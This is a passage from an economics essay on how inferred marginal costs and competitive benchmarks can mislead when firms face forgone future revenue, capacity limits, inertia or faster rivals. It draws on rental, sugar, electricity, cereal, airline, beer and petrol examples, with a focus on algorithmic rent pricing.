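| Low regret | Each earns within 200 dollars a month of the most it could | 1,275 to 1,475 |

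The first two methods give a single cost because they assume exactly how the owners behave. The other two give ranges, which widen as we allow more uncertainty or error. Even a small allowance for regret widens the range considerably, because profit hardly changes near its maximum. At a cost of 1,375 dollars, for example, 200 dollars is less than 2 percent of an owner's monthly profit, but allowing that much regret gives a range of costs 200 dollars wide.

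All four methods also need a demand model or an estimate of what the owners would have earned at other rents, and an error in either would shift the cost ranges as well as the single cost estimates.

Both ranges can exclude the true cost if the assumption about conduct is wrong. They assume that each owner acts in its own interest, so if A and B are a cartel with a true cost of 1,000 dollars, neither range includes it. But an investigator with reliable evidence that the cost is below 1,250 dollars could conclude that neither uncertainty about demand nor a small pricing error explains the rent. For apartments, that evidence would also have to account for forgone future rent.

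## What a fixed shadow cost leaves out: time, capacity and faster rivals

For airlines and hotels, as for landlords, the shadow cost of a sale includes forgone future revenue. All three may therefore earn more by turning away a customer who would pay more than the direct cost of service. Airlines differ from landlords in that an unsold seat is worthless after departure, while an apartment becomes available again when the tenant leaves.

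Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, trace the first workable system for making this choice to Ken Littlewood, who worked for the airline BOAC in 1972. Under his rule, an airline offers fewer cheap seats now if it expects strong demand later.

### The price of a single unit

Suppose a seller has one unit and a limited number of periods in which to sell it. In each period, the unit sells at price $p$ with probability $D(p)$, and serving the buyer costs $c$. Let $V_t$ be the profit the seller can expect from a unit that is still unsold at the start of period $t$. Ignoring interest,

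$$V_t = \max_p\,\big[D(p)(p-c) + (1-D(p))\,V_{t+1}\big]$$

The first term is the profit from selling now, and the second is the value of still having the unit in the next period. The best price satisfies

$$D(p) + (p - c - V_{t+1})\,D'(p) = 0$$

This is the static first-order condition with $c + V_{t+1}$ as the shadow cost. For a seller with several units, the difference between the value of its stock with and without the unit being sold replaces $V_{t+1}$. *Dynamic Run-Out Pricing for Perishable Goods* (2026) derives that when buyers have a constant elasticity of $-\beta$, the best price is $\beta/(\beta-1)$ times the opportunity cost. With an elasticity of −5, the opportunity cost is 80 percent of the price, as in the static formula. For logit demand, *Scalable Dynamic Pricing of Substitutable Products through Structure-Guided Policy Learning* (2026) gives each product's price as its opportunity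 cost plus a markup common to all the seller's products, which also matches the static result.

A firm's shadow cost can consist entirely of opportunity cost. In *Dynamic Bertrand Oligopoly* (2010), production costs nothing, but each firm still has a shadow cost because it has a limited amount to sell over its lifetime.

A static inversion can recover the right shadow cost for the date of the observed price if the demand model and the assumed conduct are right. But that shadow cost may be wrong for other dates or other prices.

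### A July tenant and an August tenant

An owner has one empty apartment. A prospective tenant will visit in July, and another will visit in August if the apartment is still empty. Nobody will visit after August. The most each visitor will pay is equally likely to be any amount between 1,000 and 2,000 dollars a month. Renting out the apartment costs the owner 400 dollars a month in wear and services. For simplicity, we ignore the rent lost by waiting a month.

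In August, the owner's best rent is 1,200 dollars. The visitor accepts with probability 0.8, and the owner then earns 800 dollars after the 400-dollar cost, so an apartment still empty in August is worth 640 dollars on average. Renting it in July gives up that 640 dollars, so the shadow cost in July is 400 + 640, or 1,040 dollars, and the best rent is 1,520 dollars.

An outsider who knows the demand would infer a cost of $1,040 from the July rent and $400 from the August rent. Both are correct shadow costs, although the apartment and its upkeep are the same in both months.

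The July figure also depends on what the owner expects in August. In the table, the July visitor is always the same, and only the owner's expectations for August change.

| Expected situation in August | Most the August visitor will pay (dollars) | August rent | Value of waiting | July shadow cost | Best July rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as July | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1,200 | 640 | 1,040 | 1,520 |
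| Competitors charge more | 1,200 to 2,200 | 1,300 | 810 | 1,210 | 1,605 |
| More apartments stand empty nearby | 800 to 1,800 | 1,100 | 490 | 890 | 1,445 |

If pricing software raised rents across a city, owners would have reason to expect both higher rents elsewhere and more vacancies. The higher rents would make waiting more valuable, and the vacancies would make it less valuable. The shadow cost could therefore rise or fall, and it would stay the same only if the two effects happened to cancel out.

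The Boston calibration gives each rental one shadow cost and keeps it for all 500 periods. Suppose a 2,000-dollar apartment has a shadow cost of 1,700 dollars, of which 1,300 dollars is forgone future rent. If landlords began to expect 10 percent higher rents with no increase in vacancies, that part would rise by about 130 dollars. With the same markup, a landlord acting alone would then do best to charge about 2,130 dollars, but the calibrated model would still give a price of about 2,000 dollars.

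That would not make 2,130 dollars the competitive rent, because charging that rent is a best response only while landlords expect high rents to last. But landlords would gain less from cutting their rents than the simulation implies. The Nash benchmark is more reliable than the monopoly benchmark, because it uses the value of waiting at the observed rents, where the researchers inferred it, while the monopoly benchmark uses the same value at rents about 25 percent higher.

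### When buildings are nearly full

A monopoly benchmark can go wrong when capacity is limited. In the market with buildings A and B, tenants fill 40 apartments in each building at the competitive rent of 1,500 dollars. If each building has only 35 apartments, too many tenants apply at that rent, and the competitive rent rises to 1,625 dollars, where exactly 35 apply to each building. Neither owner would gain by raising the rent, or by cutting it, since they would have no apartments for the extra tenants. The table compares three building sizes, all with a true cost of 1,000 dollars.

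| Apartments in each building | Competitive rent (dollars) | True joint-profit rent | Cost inferred by static inversion | Joint-profit rent calculated from that cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1,500 | 1,750 | 1,000 | 1,750 |
| 35 | 1,625 | 1,750 | 1,188 | 1,844 |
| 30 | 1,750 | 1,750 | 1,375 | 1,938 |

With 35 apartments in each building, the inferred cost is 188 dollars above the true one. That 188 dollars is what one more apartment would be worth to an owner whose building is full. It belongs in the shadow cost at the observed rent of 1,625 dollars. At the joint-profit rent of 1,750 dollars, however, each building would have five empty apartments, so another one would be worth nothing. Keeping the 188 dollars in the calculation makes the joint-profit rent too high, so coordination appears to raise rents by 219 dollars instead of 125. With 30 apartments in each building, coordination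 would not raise rents at all, because scarcity alone already raises them to the cartel's level.

Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, calculate both benchmarks for goods with a fixed supply and a sell-by date, such as airline seats. They use the standard laboratory market with two firms and a cost of 1, but give each firm a limited stock to sell over 20 periods. Because the usual formula for Nash prices no longer applies, they assume that each firm chooses all its prices in advance, then search numerically for price sequences that neither firm would want to change. The competitive price is 1.473 with ample stock and 1.693 with the stock in their main experiment. The collusive price is 1.925 in both cases.

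If an analyst ignored the stock limit and used 1.473 as the benchmark, two firms competing at 1.693 would score about 0.49 on the price index, almost halfway from the competitive level to the cartel level. If the analyst instead inferred the cost from 1.693, they would get about 1.25, which implies a joint-profit price of about 2.00. The monopoly benchmark would then be too high, as in the 35-apartment buildings.

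Friedrich and colleagues needed the correct benchmarks to judge two kinds of learning program. Late in training, one kind averaged 0.43 on a version of the profit index and the other averaged 0.23. In theory, fully rational firms would not collude within a single selling season. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last period, so firms have no reason to cooperate then, or in the period before, and so on back to the start. One kind of program learned only part of this logic, keeping prices high for most of the season and cutting them near the end. Because demand in the model is steady and predictable, the model accounts for scarcity but leaves out the gamble of waiting for a customer who may pay more.

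Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, include that gamble. In their model of markets such as rental housing, customers arrive at random, stay for an uncertain time and leave. Customers cannot choose a firm with no free units until somebody moves out. They compute the equilibrium when each firm sees only its own occupancy, when all firms see everyone's, and when the firms maximize joint profit. The gain from joint pricing shrinks as occupancy rises, because if a landlord raises its rent while its neighbors are full, the tenants who leave cannot move to them, and the neighbors gain nothing from the increase.

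In a column based on this model, Doane and colleagues argue that this could explain why Calder-Wang and Kim found such a small effect of shared software on rents. They call the possible gain from coordination "tiny" at 94.3 percent occupancy, the average for American apartments in February 2026, but they give no figure for it. At that level, a building with 200 apartments has about 11 free, so it can still take some of a neighbor's tenants. Calder-Wang and Kim also partly allowed for scarcity by letting costs rise steeply near full occupancy.

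The value of waiting also depends on uncertainty. Suppose the owner in the July example thinks the strong and weak outlooks for August are equally likely. Waiting is then worth 650 dollars on average, ten more than if August were certain to be like July, because the owner can charge more if demand turns out strong and less if it turns out weak. Froeb and colleagues find that large landlords face less of this uncertainty, because good and bad luck average out over many apartments, and that they therefore aim for higher occupancy and lower rents. Doane and colleagues extend the argument to forecasting software. If they are right, adopting the software lowers shadow costs, so a benchmark calibrated before adoption would be too high afterwards.

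It is less clear that forecasts have this effect. If the owner learned from software in July what August demand would be, the July rent would be either 1,605 or 1,445 dollars, depending on the forecast. The average is 1,525 dollars, the same as without a forecast. The owner learns about the variation in demand earlier, but demand still varies as much. The result could be different in a building with many apartments.

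Evidence from hotels suggests that static models can fail where capacity is limited. They usually predict that a merger will raise prices and reduce sales. In *Can mergers increase output?*, Kalnins, Froeb and Tschantz (2017) found that hotel mergers increased occupancy, but only in markets with high capacity utilization and uncertain demand. They therefore rejected simple models of price or quantity competition in favor of models where hotels set prices to fill their rooms under uncertain demand.

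The value of waiting also depends on how much a firm's competitors have left to sell, which the firm has to guess. *Dynamic Pricing with Uncertain Capacities* studies two firms over two periods, where neither knows whether the other is short of capacity. In the equilibrium where both charge the same first-period price, that price equals a capacity-constrained firm's opportunity cost of selling early. This opportunity cost depends on what the firm believes about its rival. New information about vacancies could therefore change shadow costs even if no apartment had been built or let.

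### An airline that does not solve the dynamic problem

A researcher could use a dynamic model instead of a static one, but would then have to assume that the firm solves the dynamic problem. Hortaçsu and colleagues could check this assumption because a large, unnamed US airline gave them its demand forecasts, its pricing code and two years of data on 300,000 flights.

The airline's pricing department sets the possible fares for each itinerary, and its revenue management department forecasts demand. A program then decides how many seats to offer at each fare. It treats every flight separately, uses no information about competitors, and ignores that it will revise its decision later. It therefore neither solves nor approximates the standard dynamic problem.

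The departments' decisions also conflict. Many fares on the menu are low enough that, by the airline's own forecasts, demand is inelastic and higher fares would earn more. The revenue management department compensates by exaggerating its demand forecasts, which makes the program choose higher fares.

Hortaçsu and colleagues tested whether either department could raise the airline's profit by changing its behavior alone. In one simulation, the pricing department removed the inelastic fares from its menu, and in another, the revenue management department changed how much it exaggerated its forecasts. Neither change raised profit when the other department's behavior stayed the same. The fares can therefore be an equilibrium of a game between departments that both want to maximize the airline's profit, even though a single decision-maker would have chosen different fares. The study did not check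 every possible combination of menus and forecasts, because there are too many.

For an inelastic fare, the static inversion gives a negative cost. This is too low, because a seat cannot have a negative opportunity cost when the airline is free to leave it empty. For the other fares, the study does not show whether the inferred cost is too high or too low.

Assuming optimal dynamic pricing would also give wrong answers. On the routes where Hortaçsu and colleagues could compute optimal dynamic prices, assuming the airline charged them overstated its revenue by 14 percent and understated total welfare by 6 percent. This part of the study covered only routes with a single carrier, but they found the same division between departments at other airlines and at hotel, cruise and car rental companies, so the problem may be common.

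### Customers who come back

Firms can also have a reason to charge less than the static profit-maximizing price. MacKay and Remer (2019), in *Consumer Inertia and Market Power*, study customers who tend to return to their previous seller, out of habit or because switching is inconvenient. A firm with such customers may keep its price low to win buyers who will be profitable later.

Suppose each tenant that A or B attracts brings the owner an extra 100 dollars a month in later profit, because some tenants renew without looking elsewhere. The owners then act as if their cost were 900 dollars instead of 1,000, and the competitive rent is 1,433 dollars. A static inversion gives a cost of 900 dollars, which is too low by the 100 dollars of later profit. In the July example, by contrast, future profit raised the inferred cost above the direct cost.

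MacKay and Remer estimated their model with data on prices, market shares and costs at American gas stations. From one week to the next, about 60 percent of customers became attached to the brand they had last used, and these customers hardly responded to price. The others had an average elasticity of −7.7. For a merger between two large gasoline retailers, the model predicted a price increase of 3.3 percent, compared with 5.9 percent in a static model.

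Their simulations explain why a static model tends to exaggerate the effect of a merger. When firms accept low margins to invest in future customers, a static model implies that their products are close substitutes. A merger between close substitutes removes a lot of competition, so the model predicts a large price increase. An analyst who ignores inertia can therefore get demand wrong even when the costs are known, and gets the costs wrong when demand is known.

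Gas stations also began raising prices about 28 days before a cost increase they expected. A static inversion would date the cost increase about a month too early. The early response would also complicate tests of conduct that compare price changes with cost changes, since part of the price change comes before the cost change.

The direction of the error can differ even within one industry. A company that sells a long-lasting light bulb loses replacement sales, so it has a reason to charge more than a static model implies. *When do firms sell high durability products?* (2025) found this incentive for compact fluorescent lamps and for incandescent bulbs that last 2,000 hours, so a static inversion would overstate their production costs. For 1,000-hour bulbs, the direction of the incentive varied. The errors were largest for large firms' products.

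*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of the field, calls static pricing a convenient assumption because it lets researchers estimate demand and marginal costs with static methods. Among the reasons to doubt the assumption, the survey lists durable products, goods that buyers can store, inventories, capacity limits and the cost of changing prices.

### Faster rivals

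The Nash benchmark also assumes that firms set prices simultaneously. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that large online retailers do not. They collected hourly prices for allergy drugs at five American retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two weekly. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest retailers changed their prices for that product 13 and 34 percent more often than usual. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30 percent more.

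In their model, a difference in speed is enough to raise prices. Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 1, minus its own price, plus its rival's price. If they set prices simultaneously, both charge 1. If one firm can instead respond immediately to the other, its best response is to raise its price by half of any increase in the slow firm's price. The slow firm therefore loses fewer customers when it raises its price than it would if its rival's price stayed fixed. It charges 1.50, and the fast firm charges 1.25. Both earn more than they would at the simultaneous Nash prices, although they have no agreement and neither threatens to punish the other.

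A static inversion gives the correct cost of 0 for the fast firm, because its price is a best response to the slow firm's price. For the slow firm, it gives 0.75, so half of the price appears to be cost. The error would be smaller in the market with A and B. If B could respond immediately to A, the rents would be about $1,536 for A and $1,509 for B, and A's inferred cost would be $1,067 instead of $1,000.

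To measure the effect, Brown and MacKay fitted a demand model to the five retailers' relative prices and market shares. They assumed that all five had the same cost, which they set to 1, and that slower retailers anticipated the reactions of faster ones. Prices in the fitted model averaged 5.2 percent above the simultaneous Nash level. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the static inversion to the model's prices and elasticities.

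| Retailer | Price (true cost is 1) | Own-price elasticity | Cost inferred by static inversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest | 1.85 | −2.18 | 1.00 |
| Second fastest | 2.00 | −2.83 | 1.29 |
| Daily | 2.02 | −2.18 | 1.09 |
| Weekly, first | 2.37 | −1.77 | 1.03 |
| Weekly, second | 2.45 | −1.72 | 1.03 |

The error is largest for the second fastest retailer, whose customers readily switch to the fastest one. It is small for the weekly retailers, whose high prices in this model come mostly from less elastic demand. The figures depend on the assumption of equal costs. Brown and MacKay supported this assumption by comparing packages of different sizes, which suggested that shipping costs were not the main reason for the price differences. They also had to approximate market shares with Google searches.

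Prices can rise further if firms commit to pricing rules. Suppose both firms in the two-firm model use software that charges 1 plus a third of the other's price. Both prices settle at 1.50, which is the fully collusive price in this market. Neither firm gains by cutting its price, because the other's software would respond with a cut a third as large. The static inversion would give each firm a cost of 0.50, although the true cost is 0.

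Brown and MacKay's later paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), studies a firm that can change prices faster than its rival and make a lasting commitment to its pricing software. The rival cares only about current profit, so the firms could not sustain ordinary collusion. The fast firm's software charges a set price as long as the rival charges a higher target price, and otherwise switches immediately to the fast firm's best response. In an example with no costs, the simultaneous Nash price is 1 and the joint-profit price is 2. With instant reactions and full commitment, the fast firm charges 1.93 and gets the rival to charge 2.15. The rival accepts because it would earn no more at any other price.

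For these prices, the static inversion gives costs of about 1.09 for the fast firm and 1.68 for the rival. The rival would appear to have thin margins, although each unit costs it nothing and it charges more than a cartel would.

An antitrust settlement provided evidence that unequal speed matters in practice. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied gasoline retailers that had all received detailed, frequent data on one another's prices until the settlement ended one retailer's access. Competition weakened and margins rose, because the retailer that could no longer follow its rivals closely was in effect committed to its own prices.

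In all these examples of unequal speed or commitment, the inferred cost is either correct or too high, and when it is too high, the prices look more competitive than they are. The same could be true in Boston if some landlords changed rents daily with software while others changed them by hand once a year. Brown and MacKay discovered who reacted to whom by recording prices every hour, which researchers cannot do with a single survey of rents.

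## How inferred costs compare with measured costs and observed mergers

In a few industries, economists can check the costs they inferred, either by measuring marginal cost directly or by observing prices before and after a merger. The inferred figures are sometimes close and sometimes far off, depending largely on whether the assumed conduct matches how firms in the industry compete.

### Sugar refiners with known costs

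Genesove and Mullin (1998), in *Testing static oligopoly models*, compared inferred costs with measured costs for sugar refining on the American East Coast from 1890 to 1914. Refiners needed 1.075 pounds of raw sugar to make a pound of refined sugar, and a trade journal published the prices of both. Genesove and Mullin used testimony and a government audit to estimate the other variable costs, such as labor, fuel and packaging, at about 26 cents per hundred pounds. At the average raw price of $3.30 per hundred pounds, a hundred pounds of refined sugar cost about $3.81 to make and sold for $4.03.

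They then inferred the same costs from prices and estimated demand, under several assumptions about conduct. Two are versions of Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities instead of prices. All refiners are alike in one version, while the other has a dominant refiner and smaller competitors that produce as much as they can. The totals in the table use the average raw price.

| Assumed conduct | Raw sugar per pound of refined (pounds) | Other costs per 100 pounds (cents) | Total cost per 100 pounds (dollars) | Error (dollars) |
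| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (measured cost) | 1.075 | 26 | 3.81 | |
| Price equal to marginal cost | 1.015 | 67 | 4.02 | +0.22 |
| Conduct estimated from the data | 1.052 | 47 | 3.94 | +0.13 |
| Cournot with equal firms | 1.096 | 0 | 3.62 | −0.19 |
| Cournot with a dominant firm | 0.883 | 0 | 2.91 | −0.89 |
| Monopoly | 0.529 | 0 | 1.75 | −2.06 |

Refiners sold an identical product at nearly equal cost and had capacity to spare, so the Nash inversion would give the second row. It overstates cost by only about 6 percent but misses nearly all of the true markup of 22 cents. Estimating conduct gives a markup of about 9 cents, and assuming Cournot competition among equal firms gives 41 cents.

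The monopoly estimate is physically impossible. Raw sugar was only 96 percent sucrose, so making a pound of refined sugar took at least 1.04 pounds of raw sugar. The estimate is also very imprecise, but a researcher who knew only this about the technology would have had reason to doubt the monopoly assumption.

The conduct estimate came from the summer canning season, when demand was less elastic. According to Genesove and Mullin's demand estimates, a monopolist would have raised the price by about a dollar in that season, but refiners raised it by 8 cents. This gave a conduct parameter of 0.04, close to perfect competition, compared with 0.10 with the measured costs. The estimate was too low because refiners competed hardest in the canning season, a mild case of the problem Corts described.

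Genesove and Mullin used the Cuban war of independence to test the models' predictions. Between the third quarters of 1896 and 1897, the price of raw sugar rose by 68 cents and the price of refined sugar by 70. The model with price equal to cost predicted a 69-cent increase in the refined price, Cournot with equal firms predicted 62, and monopoly predicted only 18. Using the correct amount of raw sugar per pound of refined sugar raised the monopoly prediction to 37 cents, so one measured cost improved the prediction of even a badly wrong model.

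They call the sugar industry extraordinarily well suited to the method, and say that a failure there would have been reason for serious doubt.

### Electricity prices below what the models predict

*Measuring Duopoly Power in the British Electricity Spot Market* (Wolfram, 1999) studies a market where two suppliers dominated and demand hardly responded to price. Most oligopoly models predict very high markups under those conditions. Wolfram estimated the markups with direct measures of marginal cost and with several methods that need no cost data. All the estimates put prices above marginal cost, but by much less than most models predict. An economist who inferred costs from prices by assuming one of those models would therefore have found costs that were too low.

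Wolfram considers three possible reasons for the moderate prices: regulation, the threat of new competitors, and financial contracts between the suppliers and their customers. Contracts can have a large effect. Suppose a generator has a cost of 24 pounds per megawatt-hour and has already sold 80 percent of its output at a fixed price. A higher spot price then raises its income on only the remaining 20 percent, so its best markup is a fifth of what it would be without contracts, for the same sales and demand slope. If the spot price is 30 pounds, the true markup is 6 pounds. Someone who did not know about the contracts would infer a markup of 30 pounds and a cost of zero.

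A model that fits the market's rules can predict markups much more accurately. Crawford and colleagues (2007) modeled how generators bid in the British spot market, including their incentive to exploit capacity limits when demand is high. Their model predicted markups of 22 to 23 percent in bids at peak demand, very close to Wolfram's estimates.

Kim and Knittel (2006), in *Biases in Static Oligopoly Models*, used measured costs from the California electricity market to check the method of estimating conduct and cost together, as Genesove and Mullin had done for sugar. The method estimated markups poorly in California, so its success in one industry is weak evidence that it will work in another.

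### When measured cost is the wrong standard

An inferred cost can differ from the measured cost and still be right, because accounts leave out opportunity cost. When demand for electricity peaks, for example, the price may have to rise above the operating cost of the most expensive plant to keep demand within capacity. *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power*, published by the Cato Institute, points out that nobody would build a power plant if prices never rose above that operating cost, because even the most expensive plant has to recover its capital costs. So part of the markup over measured cost can come from scarcity instead of market power.

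For sugar refiners, accounting cost and shadow cost were nearly the same, because refiners always had spare capacity and the market price of raw sugar was a good measure of what they gave up by using it.

For apartments, inferred costs can differ greatly from measured costs. In the example of the July and August tenants, an auditor who compared the inferred July cost with the owner's books would conclude that the inferred cost was 640 dollars too high, although it was exactly right.

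### A rough check for breakfast cereal

*Measuring Market Power in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (Nevo, 2001) also needed accounting data, and used an investment bank's estimates for Kellogg. A pound of cereal retailed for about $3. The retailer kept $0.60, which Nevo treated as a cost to the manufacturer, and production cost $1.02. That left the manufacturer with 46 percent of the retail price.

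He also used other data to bound the margin. Store-brand cereals sold for about 31 percent less than national brands, and since store brands presumably sell above cost, the true margin on national brands should be at least that large. Census figures for average variable cost gave an upper bound of 64 percent of the manufacturer's price, or roughly 52 percent of the retail price.

The table compares the median margins that Nevo's two demand models imply.

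| Assumed conduct | Margin with mixed logit | Margin with plain logit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each brand priced separately | 36% | 34% |
| Each company prices its own brands jointly | 42% | 36% |
| Joint pricing of the 25 leading brands | 73% | 42% |
| Joint pricing of all brands | | 54% |

Nevo rejected full collusion among all brands using the margins from mixed logit, but notes that he could not have rejected it with plain logit. The conclusion about conduct therefore depends on the demand model, even with cost data.

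The accounting figures are also too rough to distinguish between models that imply similar margins. Manufacturers spent about 35 cents a pound on promotions aimed at consumers, mainly coupons. If we count all of this as a marginal cost, the accounting margin falls from 46 to 34 percent, which is closer to the margin implied by separate pricing of each brand than to the margin implied by Nash pricing by the actual owners. Nevo left out promotional costs. This was conservative for his purpose, because including them would make full collusion fit even worse.

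Nevo also did not rule out coordination among some companies or on some brands. *The Evolution of Pricing Behavior in the RTE Cereal Industry* (Michel and Weiergraeber, 2018) finds strong evidence of such coordination. It estimates that manufacturers' margins were 21 percent above the Nash level before a merger in 1993 and 38 percent above it afterwards, until coordination broke down and pricing returned to Nash. A margin 21 percent above Nevo's Nash figure of 42 percent would be 51 percent, still just within his accounting bounds. Rough cost data could therefore appear to confirm the Nash assumption even when firms were partly coordinating.

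### Airline mergers

If the inferred costs and the assumed conduct are right, a model should also predict what happens when ownership changes. Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, tested this on five US airline mergers from the 1980s. He simulated each merger using pre-merger information and compared the predicted fares with the actual ones. The standard simulation, which changes only who owns which flights, did not generally forecast fares accurately.

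To find out why, Peters added information from after the mergers to the model and looked at how much of the error remained. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a third building, C, competes with A and B. Each building's demand is

$$q_A = 100 - 0.08\,p_A + 0.02\,(p_B + p_C)$$

with the letters exchanged for the others, and each has a cost of 1,000 dollars. The Nash rent is again 1,500 dollars. If one company buys A and B, the model predicts that it will charge 1,587 dollars and that C will charge 1,522.

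Now suppose the company charges 1,640 dollars, which is 53 dollars more than predicted. Occupancy records show that demand has grown, raising the number 100 in each equation to 102, which accounts for 20 of the 53 dollars. The other 33 could be due to a 55-dollar rise in costs in all three buildings. They could also be due to the company and C's owner now each giving the other's profit a quarter of the weight of their own. The two explanations imply rents for C that differ by only about 14 dollars, so even a small error in the demand model could lead the analyst to choose the wrong one.

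For the airlines, most of the unexplained change came from the supply side (costs or conduct). Peters concludes that departures from the assumed conduct were an important part of it, and that more flexible models of conduct would improve the forecasts. An earlier working paper version, which covered six mergers, was more favorable to simulation, finding that the change in ownership could account for much, but not all, of the fare changes.

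Standard simulations also keep the airlines' routes and service fixed. In *Repositioning and market power after airline mergers*, Li, Mazur and colleagues (2022) let airlines choose between nonstop and connecting service before they set fares. A competitor might respond to a merger by starting nonstop flights, which would limit the fare increase. But airlines that offered only connecting service before the merger probably had reasons, such as high costs on that route. Li and colleagues find that accounting for those reasons materially changes how likely competitors are to switch and how much fares are predicted to rise.

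### Beer after the MillerCoors venture

In 2008 the second- and third-largest American brewers, Miller and Coors, combined their US operations. The inflation-adjusted prices of Miller Lite, Coors Light and Bud Light had been falling for at least seven years. After the merger they rose by about 8 percent, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How the MillerCoors joint venture changed competition in U.S. brewing*.

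The increase for Bud Light is the hardest to explain with Nash pricing, because its maker, Anheuser-Busch, was not part of the merger. The Daily Herald's *Critics worry lack of competition could boost beer prices* reports that Bud Light's price rose at the same time and by the same amount as the prices of the merged company's beers. In the example with three buildings, by contrast, the merged company raises its rents by $87, while C's owner, acting alone, raises the rent by only $22.

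In *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture*, Miller and Weinberg (2017) tested whether a move from one Nash equilibrium to another could explain the price increases after the merger, and rejected that explanation. They estimate that prices after the merger were 6 to 8 percent above the Nash level and markups were 17 to 18 percent above it.

We can use these figures to estimate how far off the Nash inversion would have been. They imply a Nash markup of about 40 percent of price, so if the Nash price is 100, cost is about 60 and the actual price is about 107. If the demand model implies roughly the same Nash markup of 40 at the actual price, an analyst who still assumes Nash pricing will infer a cost of 67, about 12 percent too high. Both brewers' costs would then appear to have jumped just after the merger.

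A real cost increase at that moment is possible, but it would have to affect both companies and explain why prices did not start falling again in later years. Miller and Weinberg told the Daily Herald that their findings were consistent with tacit collusion, although the data alone could not rule out some other explanations.

### Costs from production data

Economists can also estimate markups from firms' production records, without a demand model or an assumption about how firms compete. If a firm minimizes its costs and can freely adjust an input, such as materials, then

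$$\frac{\text{price}}{\text{marginal cost}} = \frac{\theta}{a}$$

where $\theta$ is the percentage increase in output from using one percent more of the input, and $a$ is spending on the input as a share of revenue. Suppose a bakery spends 60 percent of its revenue on materials, and one percent more materials raises output by 0.9 percent. The ratio is 1.5, so marginal cost is 67 percent of the price.

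The two methods make different assumptions, so agreement between them would be useful evidence. But the online textbook *Markups, Market Power, and Mergers* cautions that the production method depends entirely on the estimate of the technology. If $\theta$ were estimated at 0.8 instead of 0.9, the bakery's inferred marginal cost would be 75 percent of the price.

The production method would be a poor check on rents. A landlord's main input is the building, which the landlord cannot adjust from month to month, and the records do not show the value of keeping an apartment empty until a better tenant arrives.

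### Petrol stations before and after adoption

Assad and colleagues (2024) avoided inferring costs when they studied pricing software at German petrol stations. A station's main cost is wholesale fuel, whose price is observable. Other costs, as long as they stay constant, cancel out when the same station is compared before and after it adopted the software.

The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to competitors. Stations might also adopt the software because they expect margins to change, so the researchers used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters as an instrument. These decisions depend less on conditions at any one station.

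The 28 percent rise in margins appeared only where both competing stations had adopted the software. Margins did not change where only one had. This evidence of weaker competition does not depend on assuming a Nash equilibrium.

It does not show how the software weakened competition. Programs that had learned to punish price cuts could produce this pattern, but so could the mistake that Baek and colleagues study. That mistake would not affect a station without competitors, and it need not affect a station that adopts the software when its competitors do not.

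### Checking a benchmark for rents

The Nash inversion is most likely to give accurate costs where the researcher knows which products each firm controls, firms have spare capacity, and few long-term contracts or regulations affect prices. Evidence from outside the model that firms price independently also matters, as the beer and cereal studies show. The Boston rental market meets few of these conditions. The calibration treats every rental as an independent firm, apartments are scarce, and much of the shadow cost may be forgone future rent.

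Direct information on that forgone rent would be the most useful addition. Researchers might get some of it from landlords' pricing software, as Hortaçsu and colleagues got demand forecasts and pricing code from an airline. With a landlord's forecasts and vacancy records, a researcher could calculate the value of waiting for another tenant, add the cost of cleaning and commissions, and compare the total with the calibrated shadow cost. The forecasts might be wrong, but they would be the ones the landlord used.

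A cost change of known size would also help test the model. A new fee on every lease signed would raise the cost of letting an apartment, and the calibrated model predicts how much of the fee landlords would pass on. A property tax would be a weaker test because landlords owe it even on empty apartments. Pass-through depends on both conduct and the curvature of demand, so a failed prediction would show that the model was wrong but not which part.

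Sales of buildings offer another test. If a landlord buys a close competitor's building, the model predicts how much rents in both buildings should rise. If rents don't rise, the two owners could already have been coordinating. To interpret the result, the researcher would also need to know whether the new owner renovated the apartments or changed their running costs, since such changes complicated the airline comparisons.

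For algorithmic pricing, researchers need to know when each landlord adopted the software. They could then calibrate costs to rents from before anyone used it and check whether the model predicts later rents in neighborhoods where landlords still set rents by hand. If it does, its predictions would be a more credible benchmark for neighborhoods where landlords adopted the software. Few apartments have no competitors, so the closest equivalent of the German comparison would be between neighborhoods where one landlord adopted the software and neighborhoods where several did. If rents rose above the benchmark only where several adopted it, weaker competition would be a more likely explanation than better forecasts.
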